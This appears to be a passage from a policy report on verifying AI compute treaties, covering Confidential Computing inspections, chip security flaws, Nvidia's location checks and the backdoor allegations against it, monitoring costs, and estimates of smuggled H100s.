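Confidential Computing is a hardware feature that lets an approved program run on encrypted data without revealing the data. It could help inspectors check whether a model meets a limit on perplexity without copying the model. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this kind of evaluation in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Inspectors would still need proof that the model they tested was the one the lab actually used.

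### Security, secrecy and cost

Any check that relies on a chip's own security is vulnerable to flaws in that security. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for Confidential Computing and related protections. Owners also have unlimited physical access to their chips, so Shavit wants inspectors to look for tampering in person. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress.

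Buyers, by contrast, worry that the checks will work against them. China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors after American politicians called for location checks, according to Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors, and software experts told Reuters that the company could verify locations without weakening security. A timed reply reveals little beyond the chip's identity and approximate location. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that such checks protect privacy and would let BIS approve more exports. That argument is much weaker for chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission. For these, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

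Inspections of training records threaten labs' secrets more directly. Trusted clusters limit this risk because they can release as little as a pass or fail result. Both proposals exempt small-scale computing, as do Sastry and colleagues.

The cost of monitoring chips depends on how much precision a treaty needs. Accurate monitoring might take a sensor or network tap for every chip, or millions of devices. One per rack would be far cheaper but less exact. Replacing insecure chips would cost much more. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

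Chips already sold limit what any of these methods can detect, because many lack the necessary security features and governments don't know where they all are. If the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 were all H100s and someone combined them in one cluster, they could do about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, slightly less than Grok 4's training run. Older chips will matter less as they wear out and frontier training runs grow, though better training methods will partly offset this.
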